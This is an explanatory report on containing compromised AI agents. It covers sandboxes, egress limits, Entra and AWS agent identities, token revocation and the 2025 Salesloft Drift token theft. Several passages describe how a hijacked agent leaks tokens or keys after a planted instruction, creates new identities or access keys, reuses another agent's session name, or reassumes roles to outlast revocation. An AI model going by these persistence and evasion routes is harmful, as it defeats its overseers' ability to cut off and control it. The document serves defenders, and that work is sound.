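An operating-system sandbox limits the files a process may open and, in some designs, the network addresses it may contact. The operating system blocks anything outside those limits, whatever instructions the model has followed. A coding agent might have permission to edit one project folder but not to read the developer's saved passwords. A company has to set these limits before an attack, since tightening them usually means restarting the agent.

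A sandboxed agent can still damage the project it is supposed to edit and use any credential it can read with any service it can reach. Some tools may also run outside the sandbox, as MCP tools do with Codex. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, writes in SC Media that the company's researchers found that trusted software outside the sandbox undermined sandboxing in popular coding tools.

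Microsoft is developing two products for isolating agents, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026). Its Execution Container kit gives developers operating-system controls for sandboxing an agent, while Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent in a separate cloud environment instead of on the employee's computer. Both were in early preview in June.

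### Egress control

Egress control limits the outside addresses that a device or program may contact. The device's firewall can enforce this limit, or a gateway that all traffic must pass through can. If the limit allows only listed addresses, an agent cannot send secrets to an attacker's server, even if Defender missed the injected instruction.

The agent can still change files on the device and send data to approved destinations. The list of these destinations is hard to keep short because coding agents often need software packages and documentation from many sites. A gateway in the company's office has no effect on a laptop at home unless the laptop's traffic passes through it.

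In an emergency, a defender can block the model provider's address. This prevents the harness from getting new instructions from a model that runs on the provider's servers. Commands already running will continue, and the block will not stop an agent that uses a model on the device.

### Ending the process

Killing the harness stops the agent's loop. This is usually the least disruptive emergency measure, because the developer can keep using the computer and loses only the agent's current session. It may not stop programs the agent has started, so the defender should end those as well.

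It also leaves behind any task the agent scheduled, such as the hourly script in Bao and colleagues' example. The defender has to look for such tasks and prevent the user, or a program that restarts failed software, from relaunching the agent. Files the agent changed stay changed, and its access tokens remain valid.

### Isolating the device

When a defender isolates a device, EDR software blocks the device's network connections but normally keeps a link to the security team's console, so analysts can keep investigating and end the isolation from there. The agent can no longer send data out or call remote services from that device, even at addresses the company's egress rules allow.

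Programs on an isolated device keep running. A script can continue to delete files, or collect data to send once the network returns. The defender should also end the harmful processes and check the device before reconnecting it. Isolation also cuts off the employee, and on a shared build server it interrupts every other job that needs the network.

The table shows which of five kinds of further harm each control prevents when it works as intended. Ending the process here includes ending every program the agent has started.

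| Harm | Sandbox | Egress control | Ending the process | Isolating the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files outside the project | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sending data to an unlisted address | Only if it limits the network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changing code at an approved service | Only if it blocks that service | No | Yes | Yes |
| A job already running in the cloud | No | No | No | No |
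| A copied token used from another machine | No | No | No | No |

Software can apply some of these controls faster than a person can. The summary of the Digital Defense Report describes systems that isolate a device, disable an account or end its sessions once the combined evidence of an attack passes a set confidence level. Microsoft says its automatic system stops ransomware in an average of 30 seconds, but that is a different kind of attack, and a coding agent can delete a folder or send a file in much less time. A false alarm would also cut off an employee who had done nothing wrong.

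Microsoft's October plans include narrower measures. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) reports that Microsoft envisages isolating the environment where a high-risk agent runs, or stopping the agent itself. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* reports Microsoft's claim that a company will also be able to restrict a risky agent's access without locking out the employee who uses it. To do that at a remote service, the company must first give the agent an identity separate from the employee's.

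## Limiting, tracking and revoking an agent's cloud access: Microsoft Entra and AWS

Microsoft Entra ID signs people and programs in to Microsoft's cloud services and issues their access tokens. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses Identity and Access Management to decide which requests to allow. A company can use either system to give an agent its own identity, with its own permissions and log entries.

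Entra and AWS differ most when a defender has to revoke access. Many Microsoft services accept an Entra token until it expires, without checking with Entra again. AWS checks permissions on every request, so a defender's changes to them can take effect while the agent is still working.

### A separate identity for each agent

Suppose a company runs a reporting agent for each of 20 sales teams. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity system for AI agents, an administrator creates a blueprint, which is a template for this kind of agent. Each team's agent then gets its own agent identity based on the blueprint. The administrator can disable one team's agent and leave the other 19 running.

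According to Microsoft, an agent uses its blueprint's credentials to request access tokens and inherits permissions granted to the blueprint. The agents are therefore not fully separate, and anyone who stole those credentials could probably request tokens as any of the 20.

Before issuing a token, Entra checks the company's Conditional Access policies, the rules for who can get access and under what conditions. Microsoft describes three ways an agent can get access, and each needs its own policy.

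| How the agent gets access | Example | Identity the policy must cover |
|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a user | Reading the user's email | The user |
| With its own identity | Sending a daily report with no user present | The agent identity or its blueprint |
| With its own user account | Working as a team member with a mailbox | The agent's user account |

Agents' user accounts are easy to leave uncovered, because neither a policy for all users nor a policy for agent identities applies to them. Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent by default unless a policy blocks unapproved agents. When an agent uses its own identity, such a policy can only block access, because no person is present to pass an extra check.

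Conditional Access also protects only services that rely on Entra. If an agent calls a service with an API key, a fixed secret that the service issued, Entra is not involved and cannot block the call.

In AWS, a company can create a role for each agent. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can assume. Its permissions policy lists the actions it allows, and its trust policy lists who may assume it. When a program assumes the role, AWS issues the program temporary credentials.

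A reporting agent's role might allow it to read one folder of sales data and write to another. If a planted instruction led the agent to try to copy the customer database, AWS would refuse the request. But the role would not prevent the agent from writing false figures in the folder it can write to.

### Short-lived and narrow credentials

Entra access tokens last an hour by default, and so do the credentials for an assumed AWS role. Companies sometimes choose longer sessions for convenience. AWS gives the example of an employee who starts a 12-hour role session at 8 a.m. The company removes him from its sign-in system at 9 a.m., but he can still use AWS until 8 p.m.

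An Entra token is also limited to one identity and one service, so an agent that uses three MCP servers typically needs three tokens. An agent acting for a user cannot pass on the token it received from that user. It has to exchange it for a new token for the next service, and Entra checks Conditional Access again during the exchange. If one MCP server is malicious, the token it receives should not work at the other two, provided those servers check that the token was issued for them.

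In AWS, a program can narrow a role for one task by attaching a session policy when it assumes the role. The resulting session can do only what both policies allow:

session permissions = role permissions ∩ session policy

If the role allows reading and deleting in ten folders, and the session policy allows reading in one of them, the session can only read in that folder. A program other than the agent should assume the role and pass the narrowed credentials to the agent, because a hijacked agent that assumed the role itself could leave out the session policy.

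A short lifetime limits how long an attacker can use a copied token. It does little against an attacker who steers the agent, because the agent keeps obtaining new tokens as the old ones expire.

### Tokens that work only with a key

An hour is long enough to copy a large amount of data. Two internet standards address this by making a copied token useless without a second secret. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, also known as RFC 9449, define a method that uses a pair of keys. The agent's program keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. The method then works as follows:

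1. The program requests a token and signs the request with the private key.
2. The issuer ties the token to the matching public key.
3. For each call to a service, the program signs a new proof. The proof contains the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the token.
4. The service checks that the signature is valid, that the key matches the token and that the other details match the call.

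A thief who copies only the token cannot sign a proof. Copying a proof too is of little use, because it works for only one address and one type of request and soon expires. The service can also record each proof's unique number and reject any later proof that reuses it.

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705; Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020) ties the token to a certificate instead. The program proves that it holds the certificate's private key when it opens an encrypted connection, and the service must refuse the call if that certificate differs from the one tied to the token. Certificates suit programs on company servers, but Fett and colleagues note that they are awkward for users of web browsers, which is one reason for DPoP.

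Both methods fail if the attacker also obtains the private key. A planted instruction that makes an agent send out its token can also make it send out a key stored in a file the agent can read. A hardware security module can prevent this by storing the key so that no program can export it.

Even then, Fett and colleagues warn, an attacker who can run code inside the client program can make it sign proofs for as long as the client is online. The attacker might also collect proofs dated in the future and use them later from another machine. A service can block these stored proofs by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value chosen by the service. Neither standard stops a hijacked agent from making harmful calls from its own machine, because that machine legitimately holds both the token and the key.

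A program signs each AWS request with a secret key that is part of its credentials. It never sends the key to AWS, but it stores the key with the rest of the credentials, so a thief who copies the full set can sign requests from anywhere. A company can limit this by adding a condition to the role that denies requests from outside its network. Conditional Access can impose a similar limit at the Microsoft services that support it.

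### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A credential broker is a separate program that holds a credential and makes calls for the agent, so the agent never receives the credential and can't leak it. To read a support ticket, for example, the agent sends the broker a request without a credential. The broker checks that this agent may read tickets, adds the credential, calls the ticketing service and returns the answer. With a broker, the prompt in Valenzuela's contract attack would have contained no credentials to steal.

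Okta's gateway between agents and their tools could do this job if it also held the credentials. Microsoft's option is more limited: a separate container runs beside the agent's container and obtains tokens for the agent. This can keep the blueprint's credentials away from the agent. But if the separate container passes the access token to the agent, the agent can still leak it.

The broker has to run where the agent cannot read its files or memory. On a laptop where both run under the developer's account, that separation may be weak. A broker that holds credentials for many agents is also an attractive target, and a hijacked agent can still use it to make any call the rules allow.

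In an emergency, the defender can tell the broker to refuse an agent's next call, even if the token for that call is valid for another hour. This stops the agent at once if it has no other route to the service.

### What the logs record

Entra's sign-in logs record when an agent obtained access, and its audit logs record changes to identities, such as the creation of an agent. Microsoft has added fields to both kinds of log to distinguish agents from people and ordinary applications. An administrator can filter sign-ins to show only agents, then narrow the results to one type of agent identity. The filter saves work because an agent's sign-ins may appear in any of four logs, depending on how the agent obtained access.

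Audit entries can also include the blueprint's ID. If one of the 20 reporting agents misbehaves, an investigator can use it to find the other 19, which share its credentials. But alerts that a company wrote before it had agents may miss this activity. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing rules do not recognise the new values.

Neither log shows everything an agent did with its token, so the investigator needs the log of the service that received the token. Programs reach mail, files and user records through the Microsoft Graph interface, which has its own activity log. Microsoft says this log does not distinguish agents from other identities, so the investigator has to match its entries with the sign-in logs.

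AWS CloudTrail records individual calls, typically with the time, service, action, source address and caller's identity. For a role, the identity includes a session name, which the program sets when it assumes the role. If team 7's agent assumes the role "sales-report" under the session name "team7-monday", CloudTrail records both names with each call. An investigator can then tell that agent's Monday run apart from other uses of the role.

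A hijacked agent that chooses its own session name could use another agent's name. The role's trust policy can prevent this by requiring a particular name, or a broker can choose the name instead. By default, CloudTrail records actions such as creating a server or changing a role, but not reads of individual files in Amazon's S3 storage. Unless the company turns on extra logging, an investigator might learn that an agent had access to customer files but not which ones it read.

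Several changes in these logs can suggest misuse, though each also has ordinary causes.

| Change in the log | Possible misuse | Ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|
| New source address | Someone is using copied credentials elsewhere | The agent moved to another server |
| Service the agent has not used before | An attacker is exploring | The user set a new task |
| Sudden rise in sign-ins | Someone is reusing a stolen token | A fault makes the agent retry |
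| Many refused requests | An attacker is testing the agent's permissions | An administrator removed a permission |
| New permission or credential | An attacker is securing longer access | An administrator made a planned change |

Microsoft's risk detection for agents looks for use of unfamiliar services, spikes in sign-ins and failed access attempts. Microsoft notes that detection alone does not block anything, so a company also needs a Conditional Access policy that refuses tokens to agents that Entra flags as risky. Detection should work best for an agent with a narrow routine, such as producing a daily report. A coding agent that uses different tools for each task has a less stable pattern of normal behavior to compare against.

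The pattern is even harder to read when agents share a credential. If all 20 reporting agents used one role and one session name, the investigator could not tell which machine to isolate.

### Revoking access in Entra

An administrator can stop anyone from obtaining new access tokens for a user's account by disabling the account and revoking its refresh tokens. Existing access tokens may keep working for up to 90 minutes. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post on Insinuator, the blog of the security company ERNW, explains that the service receiving a token checks only the token itself and does not contact Entra to check whether the account is disabled.

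Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes but found that they made services less reliable without removing the risk. It also rejected having services check each token with Entra, because an extra message for every call would add too much overhead.

Microsoft's solution is continuous access evaluation (CAE), in which Entra notifies services of important events. For example, an administrator may disable an account, reset its password or revoke its refresh tokens, or Entra may detect a high risk. If an administrator revokes the refresh tokens of an employee whose agent is reading her email, Entra notifies Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. At the agent's next call, Exchange rejects its access token, even though the token hasn't expired, and tells the program to get a new one. Entra then requires the employee to sign in again, which the agent cannot do for her.

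Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that it may take up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured shorter delays when it tested four services, with three measurements for each event:

| Service | Usual time until it refused the token |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams | 10 to 40 seconds |
| Exchange Online | Often up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft Graph | A few seconds to several minutes |

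High-risk events took longer, often two to five minutes even at the fast services, because Entra first has to calculate the risk. Three measurements are too few to set a reliable maximum, so a defender should still plan for Microsoft's 15 minutes. Network restrictions took effect immediately in every test, because a service can compare the caller's address with a policy it already holds instead of waiting for a message.

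Most Microsoft services do not support CAE. Microsoft's main documentation lists Exchange Online, SharePoint Online, Teams and Graph as supporting it. To find others, ERNW requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft services and looked for a marker that shows support. Of the 740 tokens it could read, 33 (about 4.5%) had the marker. The services with the marker included Azure DevOps, a code-hosting and build service to which Microsoft (2025) added CAE in August 2025.

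The 4.5% figure gives a little-used service the same weight as Exchange, so it understates how much everyday work CAE protects. The gaps still matter for agents that manage cloud systems, because ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, which creates and deletes cloud resources, or in Key Vault, which stores secrets. An agent with a valid token for either service could keep using it until the token expired.

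CAE also applies only if the program requests it along with the token. Insinuator reports that Microsoft's own applications often did not do this. A thief with a refresh token can omit the request and receive an ordinary access token that CAE cannot revoke. A company can prevent this by tying refresh tokens to a device, so that a copied token does not work elsewhere.

CAE sometimes lengthens the time a thief can use a stolen token. Microsoft lets CAE tokens last up to 28 hours, reasoning that services no longer depend on expiry to end access. If nobody notices the theft and no listed event occurs, the thief can use the token for more than a day. ERNW found these longer lifetimes at 7 of the 33 services. Requiring users to sign in again at any set interval brought the lifetime back to between 60 and 90 minutes.

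The events above concern user accounts, so they help mainly when an agent acts on a user's behalf. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes a narrower version for applications that act on their own. It covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, and the application's developer has to opt in. Disabling or deleting the application's account triggers it, as does a high risk rating. Microsoft says this version supports applications that companies build for their own business but does not mention agent identities. A company should therefore test whether disabling an agent also stops the token it already holds.

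An administrator can also trigger revocation by marking an application's account as compromised, if the account's tokens have the CAE marker (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals*, 2026). People can then sign in to the application again, so the administrator also needs a Conditional Access policy that blocks accounts marked as risky.

An administrator can stop an agent from obtaining new tokens by disabling its identity or its blueprint. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* also explains how to block every agent in the company with three Conditional Access policies, which cover agents' own identities, their user accounts and users who sign in to agents. Changes to these policies can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange Online, so when an agent acts for a user, the administrator should also revoke the user's sessions.

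### Revoking access in AWS

Nobody can cancel AWS temporary credentials before they expire. But AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS evaluates the credentials' permissions on every request, so a defender can deny all of those permissions while the credentials are still valid.

The AWS console has a button for this, labelled "Revoke active sessions". It adds a rule to the role that denies all actions to anyone who assumed the role before a cut-off time. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* puts the cut-off about 30 seconds after the click, to allow for the time the rule takes to spread through AWS. AWS therefore denies a request if:

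time of issue < time of click + about 30 seconds

Suppose a defender clicks the button at 10:20:00. Credentials issued at 9:50 stop working, and so do any that the agent obtains at 10:20:10. Credentials issued at 10:21 work normally. AWS uses the issue time to separate old sessions from new ones, so the role stays enabled and legitimate users can regain access by assuming it again.

A hijacked agent can return in the same way. If it can still assume the role at 10:21, it gets new credentials that the rule does not affect. The defender has to remove that permission, either by changing the role's trust policy or by disabling the credential the agent uses to assume the role. Doing this before clicking the button is safer, because the agent might otherwise get a new session between the two steps.

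An outsider who copied only the temporary credentials normally cannot assume the role again, so the deny rule is enough to stop them. An agent on an AWS virtual server is harder to cut off because the server can supply the role's credentials to any program running on it and renew them automatically. The defender may need to detach the role from the server.

The rule also does not affect long-term access keys, which belong to a user account instead of a role session. Requests signed with those keys do not include an issue time, so the condition never applies, and the defender must disable the keys separately. If the agent used its role to assume a second role, the defender must revoke the second role's sessions too.

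| | Entra | AWS role |
|---|---|---|
| Default lifetime | One hour | One hour |
| How revocation reaches the service | Entra notifies services that support CAE | AWS checks the deny rule on each request |
| Delay | Up to 15 minutes with CAE, otherwise until expiry | About 30 seconds allowed for the rule to spread |
| Who loses access | The user or application | Everyone with an older session of that role |
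| How to keep the agent from returning | Disable the agent or block new tokens | Remove its right to assume the role |

AWS offers the more dependable emergency stop for its own services, partly because its task is simpler. One system controls permissions across AWS, while Entra tokens go to hundreds of separate services. The comparison is also uneven because the 30 seconds is AWS's own allowance, whereas ERNW measured Entra's delays independently. Neither method can revoke tokens that another company issued, such as those stolen from Salesloft's Drift product in August 2025. To stop forged tokens, which feature in the OpenAI incident of July 2026, the issuer must replace its signing key.

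### When revocation stops other work

Defenders may hesitate to revoke a shared identity because they can't predict what else will stop. AWS warns that revoking a role's sessions cuts off everyone using the role, and that they may lose unsaved work. Those using AWS's command-line tool will also have to delete their saved credentials to get new ones, because the tool otherwise keeps the old ones until they expire.

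AWS also lets a defender write a deny rule for one session without affecting the role's other sessions. The defender must know which session is responsible, which is another reason to give each agent its own session name. Under pressure, it may still be quicker to revoke all of the role's sessions and accept the interruption.

Disabling agent identities in Entra can cause other agents to fail. Microsoft warns that some of its products may instead fall back to ordinary application accounts, which lack the tracking and controls designed for agents. A broad shutdown could therefore leave some agents running with less oversight than before.

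Mistakes also take time to reverse. Microsoft says that if an administrator disables a user account and immediately re-enables it, SharePoint Online and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange Online takes 35 to 40 minutes.

### Approval fatigue and growing permissions

A company can issue narrow, read-only tokens automatically and require a person's approval when the agent requests a new permission or tries to take an irreversible action. This is more realistic than having a person approve every token, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and people who see the same prompt all day may stop reading it.

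But each approval may leave a permanent permission behind. An agent that needed to edit a customer database once may still be able to edit it a year later. Blueprints can also spread unneeded permissions to other agents. If an administrator gives the blueprint permission to send email because one team needs it, all 20 reporting agents may gain it.

A session policy avoids some of this in AWS, since its limits last only as long as the session. Permanent permissions need regular review. Office 365 for IT Pros offers a script that lists the permissions of every application account in a company and highlights powerful ones, such as permission to send email from any mailbox. An administrator can compare this list with the logs and remove permissions that an agent has not used. The logs alone don't show whether a permission is safe to remove, since an agent may need it only for a yearly report.

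### Credentials the agent created for itself

A compromised agent with enough permissions can create a second identity before anyone disables the first. In Entra, the AgentIdentity.Create.All permission lets an application create agent identities. Conditional Access does not check a blueprint's request for the token it uses to create an identity, so a policy that blocks agents will not prevent the creation. A policy that blocks all agent identities will stop the new agent from signing in, but disabling only the original agent will not.

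An AWS agent might create a long-term access key for a user account. That key has no fixed expiry, and revoking the agent's role sessions does not affect it. The agent could also change another role's trust policy so that it can assume that role later.

After revoking the known credentials, the defender should search Entra's audit log for accounts, credentials and permissions that the agent's identity added. The equivalent entries in CloudTrail show new users, new access keys and changed trust policies. The defender then has to repeat the search for each new identity, since it may have created others. Few agents need permission to create identities or credentials, and companies can avoid most of this work by withholding that permission.

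## Stolen Salesloft Drift tokens, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies place on their websites to answer visitors and pass likely buyers to sales staff. Hundreds of companies connected it to Salesforce, the online service which stores their customer, sales and support records. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from many of these companies' Salesforce systems. The tokens alone gave them access, so they did not need to plant instructions for Drift's language model.

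### How one break-in exposed many customers

A customer's administrator connected Drift by signing in to Salesforce and approving its access. Salesforce then issued tokens that gave Drift access to the customer's records. Drift held its customers' tokens in its own cloud systems, so a single break-in there could expose all of them.

On its security page, the *Trust Center*, Drift's owner Salesloft summarises an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service. They downloaded code, added a guest user, set up automated workflows, and searched for secrets and copied some. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens. Salesloft does not explain how they got from GitHub to AWS, but the copied secrets may have included an AWS credential.

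*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what the attackers did with the tokens. The theft lasted from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. The attackers counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and exported large volumes of records. They then searched the copied data for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's analysts concluded that the attackers mainly wanted these credentials.

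Larsen told the news site CyberScoop that the attackers used a program to automate the theft from each company. Most of the work was therefore the same for each victim.

### Three minutes to export the data

Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company that used Drift on its website, published a log of the attack on its Salesforce system. The attackers first signed in with the stolen credential at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and requested a list of every type of record. Over the next two days, they examined the structure of support cases, counted accounts and users, and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. Cloudflare believes they wanted to stay under those limits to avoid detection.

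On 17 August, the attackers switched to a different server and started a bulk export of the support cases at 11:11:56. The export finished 3 minutes and 22 seconds later. They deleted the export job from Salesforce 24 seconds after that.

Once the export began, defenders had almost no time to revoke the token. But the attackers had already been making unusual requests for more than four days, so an automatic alert on those requests would have had a better chance of catching them in time. Cloudflare now recommends monitoring for large exports and sign-ins from unfamiliar places, but admits that logs of one outside service calling another can be hard to collect.

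### Why endpoint software had nothing to observe

The attackers sent their requests to Salesforce from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address. They did not run anything on the customers' laptops or servers, so EDR had no process, file or network connection to record. Neither isolating every laptop at Cloudflare nor controlling egress would have interrupted the export, because the data went directly from Salesforce to the attackers.

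Endpoint records still helped investigators. Cloudflare reviewed them, along with sign-in and network logs, to confirm that the attackers had reached only the text of its support cases. Mandiant also searched Salesloft's endpoints and found no sign of a compromise there.

The evidence of the theft was in Salesforce's logs. Deleting the export job removed the main record of it from Cloudflare's system, but Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from the logs that remained. Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers' deletions had not affected the logs at other companies either. They directed customers to three records:

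- Event Monitoring logs, which could show unusual activity by the account that Drift used.
- Sign-in records for the Drift app.
- UniqueQuery events, which record the queries that someone ran.

Customers could also ask Salesforce for the attackers' exact queries.

These records listed the attackers' requests under Drift's own account because the token was genuine. Investigators had to distinguish them from Drift's normal requests by where they came from. Salesloft published the addresses that Drift used and told customers to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. Some of the attackers' requests also carried the program name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which made them easy to find, but the address was the more reliable clue because an attacker can change the program name.

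### Who revoked what

Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) and the accounts from Salesloft, Google and Cloudflare give the following dates for containment and recovery.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Revoked all active tokens connecting Drift to Salesforce |
| 25 August | Cloudflare | Disabled Drift's account in its Salesforce system and revoked the associated secrets |
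| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce | Disabled Drift's connection to Salesforce for all customers |
| 28 August, later that day | Salesforce | Disabled all of Salesloft's other apps as a precaution |
| 28 August | Google | Announced that it had revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Took Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce | Restored Salesloft's other apps, but not Drift |
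| 16 September | Salesloft | Brought Drift back online |

The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), a notice to companies, confirms that the revocation on 20 August ended the attackers' access to customers' Salesforce systems through the Drift app. It is less clear whether the revocation interrupted a theft in progress. Google says the campaign continued until "at least" 18 August, and Cloudflare saw no activity after the 17th, so the attackers may already have had most of what they wanted.

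Salesloft's first notice also asked administrators to sign in to Salesforce again and reconnect Drift. Nobody had yet established how the attackers obtained the original tokens, and Salesloft would hold the new ones too. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs from 22 March to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. Salesloft reported no sign of further theft after the revocation, but customers who reconnected in August took a risk they could not assess. Salesforce removed that risk on 28 August by refusing all connections from Drift, including those with new tokens.

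The precaution disrupted even companies that had no data stolen. While Salesforce blocked Salesloft's other apps, sales activity did not pass between the two systems, and some forecasting tools stopped working. Salesloft had found no malicious activity in those apps. After the block, Salesloft had to help customers reconcile the two sets of records before restoring each connection.

### The scope widens

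Salesloft initially told customers that the incident affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that it was wider. The attackers had also stolen Drift Email tokens and used them on 9 August to access email in what Google called a very small number of Workspace accounts. Only accounts specifically connected to Drift were exposed. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

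This was a much larger set of credentials. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* reported that Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, and that Mandiant had seen evidence of attacks on platforms other than Salesforce and Google. Mandiant had also identified a victim that might have been a former Drift customer. If so, the company had stopped using Drift without revoking its access.

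Salesforce could revoke only the tokens it had issued, so the Drift Email tokens remained valid after 20 August, until Google revoked them. For other OAuth connections, Salesloft replaced the keys that Drift used to identify itself to outside services, which invalidated the affected tokens. Salesloft could not do this for services that customers had connected with their own API keys. Those customers had to find each service in Drift's settings, then sign in to that service and revoke the key there.

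Notification was just as fragmented. Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare learned only on 23 August that the theft had affected it, and before then had no reason to connect Salesloft's public notice with its own data. Elastic, the software company whose logging of coding agents is described earlier, received no notification. It checked its own systems after the public disclosure and found that one email account had been exposed through Drift Email but that its Salesforce system was unaffected.

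### How many organisations the theft affected

The estimates range from "a small number" to more than 700, partly because they count different things.

On 26 August, Salesforce referred to "a small number of customers". The same day, Google's Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Google kept that estimate two days later, after the scope had widened. In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had publicly confirmed they were affected.

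Google's figure is the best available guide to the scale of the attacks, because Google's staff investigated them and Salesforce had a reason to play them down. But it is an upper estimate of how many companies were exposed, not a count of those that lost data. Okta, for example, found that the attackers had tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system and failed. Later articles often drop the word "potentially" from Google's figure. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* gives about 760 Salesforce systems and 1.5 billion records. Google's report doesn't include a count of records that could confirm the second number.

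### Credentials in the exported data

Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable any passwords or keys that the attackers had found in the stolen data. Credentials usually end up in Salesforce by accident, for example when a customer asking for technical help pastes a key or a log file into a support ticket, which becomes a Salesforce record. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025) quotes a Google Cloud spokesperson who confirmed that the stolen data contained victims' secrets.

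Cloudflare had to search the same text the attackers had copied. It wrote tools to scan for the known formats of its own credentials and for strings too random to be ordinary words. The tools found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which the company replaced between 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the export. Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of the tokens.

The tickets could also contain credentials that Cloudflare had not issued and so could not revoke, such as a customer's AWS key. Cloudflare notified affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft, and advised them to replace any credentials they had ever shared in a ticket. Some of these customers may never have used Drift themselves.

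Cloudflare's log shows that on 9 August, three days before the attackers entered its Salesforce system, they tried to verify an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. They used TruffleHog, a public tool for finding secrets that Google also recommends to defenders. The token was invalid. Cloudflare does not know where it came from but thinks another Drift victim is a possible source. If so, the attackers were testing credentials within about a day of the first known theft.

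As of 26 August, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in its investigations. A possible case appeared in November, when Salesforce disclosed unusual activity through apps made by Gainsight, whose software also connects to customers' Salesforce systems. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025). Gainsight had been a victim of the Drift theft. The criminal group ShinyHunters claimed to have used secrets from that theft to get into Gainsight and reach another 285 Salesforce systems, according to Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42.

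The claim is plausible but unproven. ShinyHunters benefits from exaggerating its reach, and Krebs on Security (2025) reported in September that Google had found no compelling evidence linking the group to the Drift theft.

### Shared Signals: sending a warning to another company

Microsoft Entra can signal some of Microsoft's own services to reject a token early. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, has designed a way to send similar signals between companies. Its Shared Signals Framework defines how the messages are sent, and two other specifications define what they mean. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to a session, and Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers changes to an account's security. The foundation announced the final versions in September 2025 (OpenID Foundation, 2025).

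The company that sends the warnings is the transmitter, and the company that acts on them is the receiver. *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) explains that they first agree which types of event to exchange. The transmitter then sends each warning as a security event token, which is a message about an event, such as the end of a particular user's session, and does not grant access.

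Suppose someone steals an employee's laptop, so her identity provider ends her session. The provider also sends a "session revoked" message to the company's file-sharing service, which matches the message to her account and ends her session there too.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) allows the messages to concern "human or robotic users", as well as devices, sessions and applications, so CAEP could cover an AI agent. It works only between "cooperating" transmitters and receivers, so both companies must adopt it and agree on how to identify the same agent. The receiver also decides how to respond to a warning and may choose not to revoke anything.

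### Who uses Shared Signals

In *Why CAEP matters now*, Tulshibagwale (2025) listed Google, Apple, IBM, Jamf, Okta and SailPoint as adopters in December 2025, along with his own company, SGNL. He co-wrote the specification and SGNL sells products based on it, so he has an interest in presenting adoption as widespread. His list did not include Salesforce or Salesloft, and it does not show which of the listed companies exchange warnings with each other, or about what.

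Some evidence suggests that the products can work together. Companies demonstrated this at a California conference in October 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). Progress on a common profile for such products has since been slow. The Foundation opened the profile for comment in July 2026, according to its *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). On 15 September, the working group agreed to make changes in response to the comments and restart the review.

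Companies still contain these incidents one provider at a time. In June 2026, Salesforce detected unusual activity through Klue Battlecards, another outside app, and disabled the app's connection for every customer (Salesforce, *Security Advisory*, 2026). This protected data in Salesforce but would not by itself have revoked any access the app had to other services.

*AI Security* (Kolhe, 2026), an article by an Okta product manager, says of the Drift case that connected organisations have "no standard mechanism" to receive news of a revocation. But the final Shared Signals specifications were already six months old when the article appeared in March. The remaining problem was getting enough companies to use them with each other.

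### Cross App Access: putting the customer's identity provider in the middle

Drift connected to other services, and the customer's identity provider did not control those connections once the tokens existed. Okta's Cross App Access involves the identity provider in such connections.

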